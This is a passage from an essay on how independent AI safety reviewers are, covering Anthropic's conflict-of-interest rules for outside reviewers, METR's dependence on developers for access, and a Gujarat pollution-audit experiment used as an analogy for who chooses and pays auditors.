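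A company can't easily disguise its own model from staff who use it every day, but it can remove the names from a set of test results, mix them with results from older models and competitors' models, and ask reviewers which results should trigger stronger safeguards. If reviewers judge the same scores more strictly when they believe a rival's model produced them, the company has measured its own bias. Rivals can also test each other's models, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2025. Their commercial interests conflict, although two companies that expect to review each other again may both be lenient.

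### How independent outside reviewers are

Hiring outsiders helps only if they don't have the same stakes as employees. Anthropic sets out several tests for the organisations that review its Risk Reports. The organisation, its reviewers and their superiors must have no financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors also must not be relatives or partners of anyone at Anthropic, or live with anyone who works there. Reviewers should know how evaluations can mislead and have reasons to be candid. For example, Anthropic wants to avoid teams that "depend entirely" on AI developers like itself for their income, standing and success. Anthropic also consults its Board on the choice of reviewer.

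These rules are stricter than any that Anthropic or OpenAI has published for its internal reviewers. But they cover money and family much better than career ambition. Close friends and former colleagues can meet them, as can a reviewer who hopes to work at Anthropic next year, a realistic hope in a field with few employers. The word "entirely" also allows a good deal of dependence.

Dependence on the developer for access is the hardest kind to avoid. Hatheway notes that METR receives computing credits from the companies it works with, and that organisations without such relationships often can't get full access. An assessor who wants to return next year has a reason to stay on good terms with the company, much like a panel member who hopes for reappointment. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of the teams assessing it. METR has publicly criticised Anthropic's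 reasoning several times without losing access, which is encouraging. But readers can't tell whether another assessor softened a report, and METR wants to end companies' general right to veto what it publishes.

A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that who chooses and pays a reviewer strongly affects what the reviewer reports. Factories there hired and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. Esther Duflo and colleagues worked with the state regulator to change this for about half of 473 factories. The new system assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, rechecked some of their readings and later also paid them for accuracy. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a factory met the standard, and the factories then reduced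 their pollution.

The rechecking part of Gujarat's reform would work less well for AI, because inspectors can measure smoke from a chimney again, but nobody can easily recheck a judgment that a model is unlikely to deceive its users. Random assignment and a central fund would be easier to copy, and Hatheway proposes paying for independent laboratories with public and philanthropic money. The companies that agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of December 2026 will each choose and pay their own, as in the system that Gujarat replaced.
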